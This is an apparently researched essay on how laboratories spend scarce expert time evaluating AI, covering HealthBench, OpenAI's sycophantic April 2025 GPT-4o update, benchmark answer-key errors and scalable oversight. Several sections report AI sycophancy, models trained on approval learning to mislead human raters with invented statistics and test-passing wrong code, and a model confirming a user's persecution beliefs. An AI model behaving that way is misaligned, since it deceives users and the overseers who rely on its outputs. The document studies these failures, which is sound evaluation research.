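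For estimating a model's average score, physicians' time is better spent judging new answers than judging the same answers twice. At the HealthBench rates, 100 physician readings give a standard error of 4.2 percentage points if they cover 100 answers once, and 4.9 if they cover 50 answers twice. A second verdict makes each answer's rating more reliable, but halving the number of answers loses more precision than the second verdict adds.

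Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict where physicians would disagree, using features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion. A good predictor would make it possible to pay for second opinions only where disagreement is likely. Their best model of this kind had an AUROC of only 0.58, and a model that used the full text did no better than chance. Until someone finds a better predictor, possible harm is a more practical basis for choosing which answers get a second reading.

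In GDPval, other professionals re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and about 23 per cent of their ratings favoured the model's work. For a single comparison, that is a large chance of reversal. Over hundreds of comparisons, reversed wins would offset some of the reversed losses, but only if professionals re-examined the model's wins too.

### Errors that nobody wrote a criterion for

A professional who compares two documents can object to anything in them. GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of the PDF files it produced for GDPval, and graders could mark the files down for the squares without being told to look for them. A marking scheme for the content of a legal memo would probably not have covered this flaw.

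In medicine, a fault that the marking criteria don't anticipate may be dangerous. In the earlier example, a user on warfarin asks about back pain. The physician who writes the criteria expects models to suggest ibuprofen, and deducts 10 points for recommending it or similar painkillers. A model avoids all of these and gives sound advice about exercise and warning signs, but recommends turmeric capsules, which can also raise the risk of bleeding with warfarin. The answer meets every positive criterion and no negative one, so it scores 100 per cent. The same physician would probably have noticed the capsules in the answer. A judge trained on expert labels may miss them if no labelled example contained a similar fault.

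A general criterion such as "contains harmful advice" helps, but it shifts the medical judgement from the physician who wrote the scheme to the model that applies it. The model then needs the relevant medical knowledge, in this case about turmeric.

Artificial Analysis added a separate check for invented facts to its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Legal experts in Harvey's studies had often chosen between two thorough pieces of work by looking for invented facts, and work could meet every criterion and still contain one. Now one model lists statements that seem to have no basis in the case documents, a second re-examines each, and a single serious one reduces the task's score to zero. This catches invented facts without anyone having to foresee each one. However, the check compares the work only with the case documents, so a memo that relies on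 an overturned ruling can still pass.

Experts can look for the remaining faults by reading a random sample of the answers that scored best. If 2 per cent of those answers contained a fault that no criterion covered, a physician who read 150 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At 20 minutes each, the sample would take 50 hours to read, compared with 1,667 for every answer. The physician can then write a criterion for the fault, and the judge can apply it to the stored answers of every earlier model.

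## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: expert testers against user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's own testers had felt that something was off, but users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

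In its first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It described the testers' doubts only in its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

### A new reward for thumbs-up

In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update combined changes in how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

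A modest change in weights can have this effect. After the release, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Suppose training had compared that reply with a candid one. The scores here are invented, since OpenAI gave no weights in either account:

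| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total, thumbs weighted 20% | Total, thumbs weighted 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The main signal favours the candid reply throughout, but training pushes the model towards flattery once the thumbs ratings count for more than a third of the total. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, but a reply can get a thumbs-up and still have problems.

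### Good numbers and an uneasy feeling

Before release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. Its safety tests could block a release, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

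The doubts came from hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's written principles for model behavior. That made them experts on how ChatGPT was meant to behave, but not on how it affects someone with delusions. OpenAI mentions no clinicians in its description of the review.

Published accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. In that case, OpenAI lost the most useful part of the warning, the specific concern about sycophancy,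 before making the decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

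### How much a few doubts should count

At Meta, specialists did not see the Knin cartoon until the Oversight Board took an interest in it. OpenAI's update did reach people who could recognise its fault, and some of them did. But OpenAI had no rule for cases where a few experts had doubts and the average rating from many users was favourable. It decided case by case and, in its own words, launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

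Those signals deserved less weight than they got, because they measured how much users liked the replies, not whether the replies were good for them. The trial was also a poor independent check. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-up among the trial's results, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the trial.

There is a reasonable case for the company, however. The newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common in AI development, their faults are hard to pin down, and OpenAI had something like hundreds of other signals to consider. It says relying on a tester's impression "feels risky". Hindsight may also make the testers look more reliable than they are, because false alarms don't lead to public apologies. OpenAI did not disclose how often the testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out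 to be fine.

Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate updates have a serious fault in behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 and about 45 of the 90 sound ones. If the laboratory blocked every update that made testers uneasy, it would block about 45 sound updates to stop 8 faulty ones. Testers' unease raises the chance of a serious fault only from 10 to about 15 per cent, which is too little for a veto but enough to justify a closer look.

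OpenAI could have taken that closer look by having the old and new versions each answer 200 requests for personal advice, then asking clinicians who didn't know which version wrote which reply to mark those that endorsed a bad plan. Clinicians would be a better choice than lay raters, who tend to overlook endorsement when it sounds warm. If the share of replies endorsing a bad plan rose from 10 to 25 per cent, the difference would be about four times its standard error. At 20 minutes a reply, the clinicians would need about 133 hours, which is not much for a product that had 500 million weekly users. If the testers couldn't say what bothered them, they could first have marked the replies that felt wrong, to help identify what those replies had in common.

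After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, a trial phase for volunteers and fuller notes on known limitations. These commitments give testers' doubts a formal role, but OpenAI did not specify how many doubts are enough to block a launch, who weighs them, or what evidence would settle them.

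A similar problem had arisen with more formal evidence. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months. The study couldn't show that heavy use caused the harm, but a break reminder takes little effort to add and is easy to reverse, so it should need less proof than a change that is hard to make and hard to undo.

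### Training on approval changes what raters miss

Faults that a rater misses do more damage when a laboratory trains a model on the ratings, because the model can learn to produce them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small, now obsolete models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually rewards a model with an automatic score that imitates people's approval.

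Wen and colleagues trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They used two different rewards, one imitating people's judgements of such arguments and the other imitating users' preferences on Chatbot Arena. A second model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

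The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in that time. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

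| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Judgements that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judgements that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

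Approval rose although the models barely improved at the tasks. With the task-specific reward, the freelancers did worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the students' own tests while still being wrong. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

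The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, so a laboratory that used the old share to correct its scores would not correct them enough.

The experiment had serious flaws, however. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to give answers that sounded right instead.

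The three researchers reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. In the rerun, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers became more persuasive.

Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique by Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, they argue that many companies shorten texts in training, and that withholding the passage simulates a person who has no time to check it. The second point is somewhat persuasive, because a generalist who rates an answer about chemotherapy is in a similar position. But the original paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't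 mention either restriction. The experiment is best read as showing what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward has the information needed to find the right answer. The rerun suggests that supplying that information can remove much of the problem.

### Where the flattery comes from

Training on approval probably isn't the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Most of it was present before preference training, the stage in which a model learns from replies judged better or worse than others. That stage increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and reduced it in most of the others.

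These results do not rule out the thumbs signal as a cause. None of the three models was trained on reactions from a live product's users, which Chandna and colleagues stress differ from the ratings of paid annotators. The results are consistent with OpenAI's statement that user feedback probably amplified the shift, and with the report that the March version was also sycophantic. If user feedback only amplified existing sycophancy, removing the thumbs signal would reduce the problem without solving it.

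People do tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. More recent evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for conversations with Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that weren't really their own. In some, for instance, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted.

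The most common severe cases involved false beliefs, and these occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Escalating conversations with a thumbs-down would therefore tend to find fewer of these cases than a random sample of the same size. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, so replacing users' ratings with such a model would not reliably fix this.

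### Clinicians for sensitive conversations

By October 2025 OpenAI was asking clinicians about the kind of replies that its model designers had found hard to describe. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom had worked on mental health in the preceding months. They wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated ChatGPT's replies, and advised on the general approach.

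Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found fewer undesirable ones from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o:

| Subject | Replies reviewed | Fall in undesirable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 507 | 42% |

The post gives only the relative falls, not how many of the new replies the clinicians still considered undesirable. OpenAI's automatic grader showed a larger improvement in replies about psychosis and mania. The share it marked as falling short dropped from 73 per cent with the August version of GPT-5 to 8 per cent, a fall of almost nine-tenths. The two results can't be compared directly because the conversations and the older model were different. But OpenAI would need clinicians to mark the replies that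 the grader passed before it could rely on that 8 per cent.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of replies. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they rejected half the replies, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they rejected a fifth. Either way, a single clinician's verdict is a weak basis for approving a reply to someone who may be suicidal.

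Auditing random conversations would be a poor way to find these cases. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a clinician would have to read roughly a million messages to find 100. The company therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen to provoke bad replies, and warns that the error rates from these tests don't represent ordinary use. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases. If such tests had existed in April, OpenAI would have had a measurement to consider alongside the testers' unease.

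Clinicians and users could still disagree. GPT-5, released in August 2025, flattered users less than GPT-4o, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

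In 2026 OpenAI began using its clinicians to help design rules as well as judge replies. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when to create a note and how long it should count. Each of these decisions applies to every later case, as a clearer instruction for Meta's reviewers does. In internal tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the notes improved safe responses by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm.

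OpenAI reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that the wider network, which now has more than 260 physicians, has reviewed more than 700,000 health answers, or about 2,700 per physician. At 20 minutes an answer, each physician would have spent 900 hours, so they probably worked faster. Researchers turn the physicians' comments into marking schemes, as with HealthBench. In one comparison, a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant higher than answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access but no AI.

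## Virology and physics tests: when the model outperforms its examiners

In OpenAI's comparison, physicians wrote worse answers than the model, but other physicians still judged which answers were better. Laboratories generally let experts make the final judgment and use it as the reference label. In parts of virology and physics, though, models now answer test questions more accurately than most of the people qualified to mark them, so a laboratory that always treats the expert as correct will mark some right answers wrong.

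### Virologists tested on their own specialities

In 2025 SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, released the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

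For the human baseline, SecureBio asked virologists which areas they knew best and gave each a set of questions from those areas. Nobody lost marks for being weak in a colleague's speciality. SecureBio then compared the models with each virologist on that person's own questions:

| | Score | Virologists outscored on their own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, average | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
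| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |

These models are now old, and a model no longer has to be a leading one to match the experts. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an open model that did no better on the test than other open models but roughly matched the experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, ranks the open-weight model Beam among the best on the text-only questions, where experts averaged 21.1 per cent.

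The human score depends heavily on the questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a human average of 40 per cent on a separate set of 350 unpublished SecureBio questions, and every model in the report scored higher. But the same models scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, so a model that does well on one biology test doesn't necessarily do well on another.

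The virologists' score of 22 per cent does not mean that they are usually wrong at work. In one version of the test, they must identify every correct statement in a list. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75 per cent of the time gets all five right only 24 per cent of the time (0.75⁵), if the errors are independent. SecureBio adds that each reference answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual virologists were surprisingly bad at predicting it.

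Grading the model against one virologist's answers instead of the agreed ones would therefore be a mistake. If the average scores held on the same 100 questions, o3 would get about 44 right and the virologist 22. Even if the virologist's 22 were all among the model's 44, the model's other 22 correct answers would count as errors. A virologist who read the model's explanations might recognise some of those answers as correct, but might also reject them for contradicting the virologist's own view.

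SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. It did not report who was right.

### Physicists who corrected their own solutions

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did settle such disagreements. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Many contributors wrote their problems by changing the parameters of a calculation in one of their recent papers. One contributor took about a day to adapt a gravity calculation from five dimensions to four, and the researchers estimate that other experts would have needed several days without AI. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

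The test covered five language models, each with tools for searching the web and running code. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. Without web access, Astra and Opus each solved 46. Astra's run with web access cost $116, or $2.33 a problem. An eight-hour day at Mercor's average rate for experts costs $760, more than 300 times Astra's cost per problem.

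Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess, so they didn't need a model judge to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No agent solved it, and the expected solution relied on a loose reading of the question. Several more of Astra's answers didn't match the experts' solutions at first, but when the experts rechecked their work, they found and corrected subtle errors, and Astra had been right in every one of these cases.

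The 98 per cent score comes from a single run on only 50 problems, so it is also consistent with a true success rate of about 90 per cent. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so an expert and an agent could in principle share a mistake. Such a mistake could go unnoticed, because nobody had a reason to recheck a solution when the answers matched. Independent errors rarely produce the same unusual number, but two people who copy a faulty formula from the same paper can arrive at the same wrong answer.

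Calculation is also only part of a physicist's job. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when the original proves too hard. The researchers did not measure this, but if they are right, a laboratory should still ask physicists whether a research plan is worthwhile, even if it no longer needs them to do the calculations.

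### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The physicists had to defend only 50 solutions, whereas Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a widely used test of expert knowledge, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by HLE's developers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, describes how the questions were selected. Contributors first submitted each question to several leading models. A question usually went forward only if every model failed it, although a multiple-choice question could go forward if only one model got it right. The best questions won prizes of $500 or $5,000.

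This filter keeps hard questions, but it also keeps questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. Suppose that each attempt was a separate question, that 3 per cent had a wrong reference answer, and that the models were marked wrong on all of those. The 2,100 faulty questions would then make up 16 per cent of those that passed.

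Human reviewers had little chance to remove errors from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The developers told reviewers to spend three to five minutes on each question and not to solve any that would take longer than five. They acknowledge that they did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full, and they later paid members of the public to report errors.

How many faulty answers remained is disputed. The AI research organisation FutureHouse compared biology and chemistry answers with published research and judged about 29 per cent wrong or misleading, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The developers' own estimates are lower:

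| Audit | Subjects | Whose objection counted | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | All | Auditors', after discussion with authors and organisers | 15.4% |
| Developers | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers' | about 18% |
| Developers | Biology, chemistry and health | Any one reviewer's | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | FutureHouse's, from human and AI review | about 29% |

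Much of the dispute is therefore about how many people must object. The developers have a reasonable case for requiring more than one, because a reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer others doubted. They also argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and don't appear in the literature. That may be true, but everyone else then has to take the contributor's word for those answers.

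At Alibaba, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*, using outside experts, model-generated answers and a final decision by in-house experts. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Many revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong reference answers.

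Their results allow a better estimate of the share of wrong answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points, from 14 to 52 per cent, on the text-only questions whose wording or answer they changed, and by 10 points on all text-only questions. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 26 per cent of the total (9.95 / 38.04). Most of the other models' results imply almost the same share. Some of the changes only repaired garbled notation, so the share of wrong answers must be lower, which makes the developers' 15 per cent fairly plausible.

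Alibaba develops the Qwen models, and using models to look for errors could bias the corrected answers towards those that models tend to produce. But the Qwen model in the main comparison gained 8 points on the full set, no more than its competitors.

One correction shows how an expert can get a question wrong in their own field. The question was about a technique in which one model proposes words and another accepts or rejects them, and it asked what fraction of the words the second would accept if the two models were identical. The contributor answered "less than 1" because chips can round the same calculation differently. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is correct in theory. Because the contributor was describing real hardware, an expert had to decide what the question meant as well as what was true.

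### From answering questions to settling disputes

As models improve, a mismatch with the reference answer becomes more likely to be the reference's fault. Take 1,000 questions, 150 of them with faulty reference answers, and assume that a model is equally accurate on every question and never gives the same wrong answer as the reference:

| | Model right 30% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
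|---|---|---|
| Mismatches where the reference is sound | 595 | 85 |
| Mismatches where the reference is faulty | 150 | 150 |
| Share of mismatches with a faulty reference | 20% | 64% |
| Measured score | 25.5% | 76.5% |

An expert who reviewed the weaker model's 745 mismatches with the reference answers would mostly confirm that the model was wrong. The stronger model has only 235 mismatches, and in nearly two-thirds of them the expert would find that the reference was faulty. Faulty references lower the stronger model's score by 13.5 points and the weaker model's by 4.5, so the measured gap between the models is 9 points too small.

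This gives laboratories a simple routing rule: escalate a question when strong models reject its reference answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied a version of this rule to statistics exams. The researchers manually reviewed every multiple-choice question on which at most one model had matched the answer key. They found two errors in the key for a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, and none in the keys for the other two exams that had multiple-choice questions.

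The rule can't find mistakes that the models and the reference share, such as an outdated figure from the same textbook, so the laboratory still needs to audit a sample of matching answers. Faulty references also undermine the methods for correcting a cheap judge's score and the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved on how many expert ratings a weak judge can save, because both treat the expert ratings as correct.

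Physicians often disagreed over HealthBench answers, so a second expert's opinion may not settle a dispute. A check that doesn't depend on who performs it is better. Physicists can repeat a calculation by another method, and in mathematics a computer can verify each step of a formal proof. Chandra and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which the company released with a formal proof in September 2026. With such a proof, a mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, which still requires expertise but takes much less time than checking every step.

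In virology, the equivalent check is an experiment. SecureBio said it and others would study whether AI assistance improves results in real laboratories. Experiments are slow, and a laboratory wouldn't want to run one to settle a question about a dangerous method. For such questions, the best available reference may still be several specialists who explain their reasoning and cite their evidence.

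### Can an assistant make up for missing expertise?

Another proposal, called scalable oversight, is to help less knowledgeable people judge a stronger model, often with the model's help. Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching" in 2021 as a way to test it. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts judge how well they did only at the end.

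*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind with a now-obsolete chatbot. Participants answered difficult exam questions, or had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story. Those who could talk to the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

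Bowman and colleagues' experiment was small, with five participants per task and 100 questions each. They excluded one person from each task for doing too well without help. The experiment used existing answer keys in place of the final experts, so the design would not work in a field where the keys are unreliable.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, offer a less encouraging explanation for the gains. They reanalysed the exam data and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows 30 of 100 answers and the chatbot gets 60 per cent right on any group of questions. Together they score 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72, well above either alone, although the person never caught a chatbot mistake. If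 the chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time, the same strategy adds only 1.5 points to the chatbot's own score, and a person who knows no virology would add nothing.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with GPT-4, also now obsolete, and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. In one, 192 people answered specialised questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This helped when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a 3-point loss on the questions it got right would cancel a 9-point gain on those it got wrong.

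In the other study, participants checked GPT-4's answers by searching the web, and half also received GPT-4's advice on how to check them. The advice did not help overall. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Google's contractors could face the same problem if they assumed an answer about chemotherapy was right and then searched for evidence to support it.

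*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful result. Its system helps people without software training plan a website by breaking the plan into small choices, which they make by selecting or ranking options. The measure was the share of a user's hidden requirements that appeared in the finished plan. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this share rose from 36 per cent after ordinary conversation to 55 per cent with the system, which is the paper's headline 54 per cent relative improvement. Google's standard coding tool, which asked the user no questions, reached 46 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system's gain over the standard tool was only 2 percentage points.

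Another model simulated most of the users in these tests. The task also suits non-experts unusually well, because people decide for themselves what they want from a website. A non-expert who can choose between two page layouts still can't tell which of two virology answers is correct.

### Models that give way to an expert

Even when a model is right and an expert is wrong, the model may change its answer once it learns that they disagree. Tang and Lin (2026) tested this in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* with 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage containing the evidence. After a model answered, they told it, without giving reasons, that another assistant "specialized in the domain" disagreed. In separate runs, they either stated no speciality for the other assistant or only asked the model to reconsider.

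All five models in the main test became less accurate after the specialist disagreed, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. They were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but they had far more right answers to lose. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, b the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and h the share of right answers that it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

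Revision helps only if b / h is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, b is the chance that it corrects a wrong answer and h is the chance that it abandons a right one. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. In a further test, the specialist also gave an argument. GPT-4o-mini had first answered 91.8 per cent of those questions correctly. It corrected 70 per cent of its initial errors but abandoned 27.7 per cent of its right answers, so its accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

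The expert label only partly explains why models abandoned right answers. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9 per cent of its right answers when an assistant labelled as a specialist disagreed without giving reasons, and 10 per cent when the assistant had no stated speciality. Across the five models, the label's own effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.4. Most of these models are old, and newer ones varied widely in a smaller test. After a specialist disagreed, GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points, Grok 4.5 lost 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost none.

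These figures probably overstate the damage a real expert would do. Tang and Lin's specialist always contradicted the model, so it was wrong whenever the model had been right. A physicist who has done the calculation would object more selectively, and a model would often be right to reconsider. But the experiment is still a good reason to be wary of objections that carry authority and no evidence.

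When models were told to change an answer only if the passage supported the change, the number of right answers that three of them abandoned fell from 171 to 76. The instruction helped less when the specialist gave an argument. It is safer to save the model's answer before it sees the expert's, as Chandra and colleagues effectively did by comparing finished solutions. If the two answers differ, the laboratory can show the model and the expert each other's working, without names or titles, and have someone check the step where the two solutions diverge.

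## Dividing a fixed number of expert hours

Physicists who recheck a disputed solution can't spend that hour reading answers that nobody disputes. All ten cases involve a choice like this, though in some of them nobody made it deliberately:

| Case | Who routes | On what signal | Are unescalated items audited? | Does the truth arrive later? | What experts spend time on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
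| Google's Gemini raters | The rater | Not knowing the field | No audit disclosed | Rarely | Not disclosed |
| Cervical smears | The first reader | Abnormal or reactive cells | Yes, at least 10% | Yes, when a lesion appears | Confirming abnormal slides |
| Swedish breast screening | Software | A risk score of 10 | No, but a radiologist reads every image | Yes, as interval cancers | Second readings of the riskiest tenth |
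| Meta's moderation | Reviewers, lists and a ranking algorithm | Doubt, prominence, likely error | No audit caught the Knin or Colombian errors | Sometimes, through appeals | Context and exceptions |
| Learning to defer | A trained rule | The expert's predicted advantage | Only if the laboratory adds an audit | The training records require it | Items where the expert should do better |
| Chains of model judges | Each judge | The judge's own confidence | No, but people label a calibration set first | Rarely | The calibration set and the leftovers |
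| Google DeepMind's scoring method | A weighted lottery | The judge's expected error | Yes, every item has a chance | Not needed | Correcting the average score |
| HealthBench and GDPval | Nobody, item by item | None | Physicians checked HealthBench's judge on 34 criteria | No | Writing criteria, comparing finished work |
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | OpenAI, case by case | Users' approval, testers' unease | No release test for sycophancy | Yes, within days | Hands-on testing |
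| Virology and physics tests | The test's developers | A model contradicts the reference answer | Seldom | Sometimes, through a proof or experiment | Writing questions, rechecking answers |

In four of the cases (Google's raters, the first readers of smears, Meta's frontline reviewers and the model judges in a chain), escalation depends largely on the cheap rater noticing a problem. These escalation rules miss the cheap rater's confident errors unless another signal exposes them, as GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed the errors in the physicists' solutions.

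Only the smear laboratories and Google DeepMind's method routinely send experts a random share of what the cheap rater passed. The Swedish trial didn't need to, because it could wait and count interval cancers to learn what screening had missed. Laboratories that rate chatbot answers have to pay experts for that information.

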